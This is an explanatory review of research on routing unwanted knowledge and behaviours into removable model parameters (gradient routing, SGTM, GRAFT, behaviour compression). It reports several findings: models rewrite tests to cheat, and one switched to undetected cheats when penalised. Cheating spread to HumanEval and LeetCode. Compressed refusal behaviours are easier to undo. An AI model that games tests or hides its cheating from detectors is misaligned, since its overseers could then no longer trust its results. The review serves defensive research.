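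In a real network, absorption could also strengthen itself. If the removable region's contribution is a product, $v = v_1 v_2$, the gradient for $v_1$ is proportional to $v_2$, so a region that already contributes more will get larger updates, including from unlabelled examples.

Cloud and colleagues found signs of absorption when they labelled only a few words. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. Unrouted words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. By contrast, a design that sent labelled stories through a separate set of MLPs failed unless every forest story had a label. Only one set of MLPs was active for each story, so the set used for labelled stories could not reduce the error on unlabelled ones.

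They also routed 20 virology words in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the region damaged the model's handling of ordinary text at least as much as its handling of virology. After a little fine-tuning on ordinary text and two virology examples, the loss on virology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on ordinary text was only 0.032 higher. The increase on virology was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words, so the deletion had removed more than the model's ability to predict those words.

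### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserved a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and sorted the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved part during the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | On | Reserved only |
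| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Labelled wanted | Off | All except reserved |

The last group trains the model to work without the reserved part, which reduces the damage from deleting it.

The first version of gradient routing masks gradients at the neurons' outputs. This stops gradients from passing back through those neurons, which distorts the training of earlier layers. It also leaves some weights unprotected, because the matrix that takes the neurons' outputs as input is still updated on labelled text. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets those for the protected weights to zero in every layer.

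To test the method with missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. They call this share leakage, but it measures how much knowledge ends up in the remaining parameters, not how far behaviour spreads to other tasks. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

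They also looked for absorption directly, by measuring unmasked gradients on Spanish text. The reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. The other weights received updates of similar size from both, which is weaker support for absorption than the low leakage figure suggests. But the size of an update does not show what the model learns from it, so the direction of the updates may explain why this result differs from the leakage figure.

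A more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so articles on other subjects could still contain biology. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table expresses each loss as a compute penalty, where 95% means that ordinary training would reach the same loss with 5% of the computation. The last column shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to restore the biology knowledge.

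| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more of the related sciences than the strict filter. It also removed more biology than the filters when the researchers compared checkpoints with equal loss on other subjects, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Its compute penalty on general knowledge was 5% or 6%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The filters have negative penalties because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on other articles.

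RMU fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its representations of unwanted text, but the model relearned the knowledge in only 50 steps. SGTM's advantage over filtering in the last column is less certain. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered checkpoints that were equally good at general knowledge, the SGTM model relearned biology in about as many steps as the model trained with the weak filter.

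### Retain and forget adapters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, and a detector can label them as they appear. Penalising the misbehaviour that the detector catches can teach the model to misbehave in ways the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use the detector only to choose which parameters each example updates.

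GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two equal groups of neurons to every MLP, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active when the model generates an answer. If the detector flags the answer as reward hacking, training on it updates only the forget adapter. Otherwise it updates both. The developer also trains the retain adapter alone on a separate task that offers no way to cheat, and deletes the forget adapter at the end.

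The software doubles the forget adapter's gradient on flagged answers. Without the doubling, a flagged answer would change only one of two equal adapters, so flagged hacks would receive about half the reinforcement of unflagged ones. The detector would then act as a mild penalty, which the method is meant to avoid.

Ward and colleagues chose extra neurons because LoRA additions localised behaviour less well. If two unrestricted additions change the same weight matrix, as in $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, the loss has the same gradient with respect to both, so they learn the same thing from every unlabelled example, as $u$ and $v$ do above. Separate neurons can specialise because they have their own inputs and outputs.

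The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into a target number. The model returned its solution and the program that tested it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The detector caught tests rewritten to accept anything, but missed two other kinds of cheating, including deleting the rule that each number be used once.

| Model | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
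| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped rewriting tests in the detectable way and deleted the rule instead. A developer who relied on the detector would have thought the model was honest. GRAFT nearly eliminated cheating and raised the share of problems solved honestly by 16 to 19 percentage points, depending on the figures used. In the control, deleting the parameters without routing the behaviour into them was not enough.

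This result is not evidence of absorption. While both adapters were on, the model already earned full reward through the detectable cheat, so training put little pressure on it to discover the others. GRAFT also had no advantage over inoculation prompting when cheating was possible on only half the prompts.

### When the detector misses cases

Six smaller tasks are a better test, because in some of them the model kept producing undetected cheats throughout training. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The detector misses "indeed". Training with a penalty made the model say "indeed" constantly, but deleting GRAFT's forget adapter suppressed all four words.

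Ward and colleagues then made the detector randomly miss some of the cheats it could normally catch, testing detection rates of 100%, 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT left less cheating than the penalty did at every rate, and often reduced cheating substantially even at 10%, but it often did worse on the intended task. In these runs, GRAFT trained the retain adapter partly on the same tasks with a penalty for detected cheating, so the results do not test routing alone.

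Which cases the detector misses can matter more than how many it misses. In an addition task with the same four words, the detector originally caught "indeed" and missed the other three. When the researchers reversed this, so that the detector caught the other three and missed "indeed", the GRAFT model still cheated about 60% of the time. Before training, roughly four in five of the model's cheating answers to this task had contained "indeed", so the reversed detector probably caught too few cases to train the cheating into the forget adapter.

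Routing can also fail because it leaves the reward unchanged. In one version of a sorting task, the model copied every list instead of sorting it, so it produced no correct answers for either adapter to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it lowered the reward for copying.

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on coding examples, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only 20% of the cheating examples. They then tested it on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. The model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time. When the prompt didn't ask for cheating, nearly all methods cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, so they differed little. Each method had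 only one training run.

This result can't come from the model failing to discover undetected cheats, because the examples were fixed. The forget adapter may have acted like the vector in preventative steering, by already supplying the cheating. Alternatively, the unlabelled examples may have mainly changed the forget adapter, which is absorption in a narrower sense. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory runs on the small tasks, they did not find the clear separation in gradient size that Shilov and colleagues reported.

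How much wanted behaviour is lost depends partly on whether training includes a step that trains the retain adapter alone. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six small tasks and below the original model's in another. Skipping it made no significant difference with Qwen3-8B.

### Compressing a behaviour after fine-tuning

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, concentrate a behaviour without labelling individual examples. They begin with an ordinary fine-tuned model and the difference $\Delta W$ between its weights and the original's. A mask $M$ then decides which parts of the difference remain:

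$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W$$

The mask consists of gates that open or close whole rows and columns of $\Delta W$. Training continues on the same task, with a penalty for open gates and a limit on how far the task loss may rise. The pressure to close gates grows when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above. $\Delta W$ is trained along with the gates, so the behaviour can move into the parts that are still open. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to refuse harmful requests, this closed 81% of the mask, compared with 28% to 34% when only the gates were trained.

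The researchers compressed three behaviours in each of four models.

| Trained behaviour | Share of mask closed | Strength: fine-tuned | Strength: compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 100% | 97.5–100% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% |
| Shakespearean style (score out of 5) | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 |

Style lost much of its strength, perhaps because it depends on more of the network. The remaining part is sparse only in relative terms and can still be much larger than a typical LoRA addition.

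Lin and colleagues describe the remaining part as necessary by construction. Every weight outside it has its original value, so removing it restores the original model exactly. But subtracting the full weight change from any fine-tuned model also restores the original, so this kind of necessity does not show that each remaining piece matters. The researchers did not test the pieces separately.

Their experiments on reversal are more informative. They optimised an extra input to push each compressed model back towards its original behaviour without changing its weights, and did the same for ordinary fine-tuned models. The compressed model ended closer to the original in all six combinations of model and task that they compared. This shows that concentrating a behaviour makes it easier to reverse, though not always fully. In one model, the refusal rate returned almost to its original level,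 but in another it fell only from 97.5% to 69.0%, still well above the original 25.5%.

Easy reversal is a weakness if the behaviour is a safeguard. Lin and colleagues warn that compression concentrates a safety behaviour into a smaller target, and suggest that developers either keep such behaviours distributed or avoid releasing compressed models.

### A removable behaviour can still spread

Later layers can use the removable region's output on any prompt, so storing a behaviour in that region does not determine when the model uses the behaviour. Ward and colleagues tested this by giving two other sets of programming tasks to a Qwen3-8B model that had learned to cheat on number puzzles.

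| Model | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

With both adapters on, cheating spread to both sets. On LeetCode, the model mostly copied the expected answers from the visible test into its program, which it could not do in the number puzzles. Deleting the forget adapter removed this new form of cheating as well. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, cheating stayed within about two percentage points of its original rate, and deletion lowered task performance by three to seven points.

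Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated more, about 29% on HumanEval and 63% on LeetCode. But they also cheated more on the number puzzles, so the comparison does not show whether routing limited the spread before deletion.

Deletion removes the behaviour from the training task too. This suits a developer who never wanted the model to cheat, but not one who wants to keep a behaviour on one task and prevent it elsewhere. The second developer could switch the region on for that task alone, if it works well when on and she can recognise the right prompts. Shilov and colleagues found that their strictest masking left the model poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version reduced that penalty to 30%, but deletion then removed less of the model's biology ability, with a penalty of 88% instead of 99%.

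The compressed models provide some evidence about the behaviour's spread to other tasks while it is still active. Lin and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, then measured their MMLU accuracy.

| Model | MMLU: original | Fine-tuned | Compressed | Refusal: fine-tuned | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% | 46.0% | 42.2% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 54.1% | 55.3% | 54.8% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
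| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 50.1% | 57.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.5% | 47.1% | 48.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

In all four models, compression brought accuracy closer to its original level, whether fine-tuning had raised or lowered it. The change was largest in Mistral, which recovered 6.9 of the 9.7 points it had lost while its refusal rate fell by only 2.5 points. Concentrating the weight change may therefore have reduced its side effects. However, the compressed models also refused slightly less often, and in two of the four the differences in accuracy were about a point.
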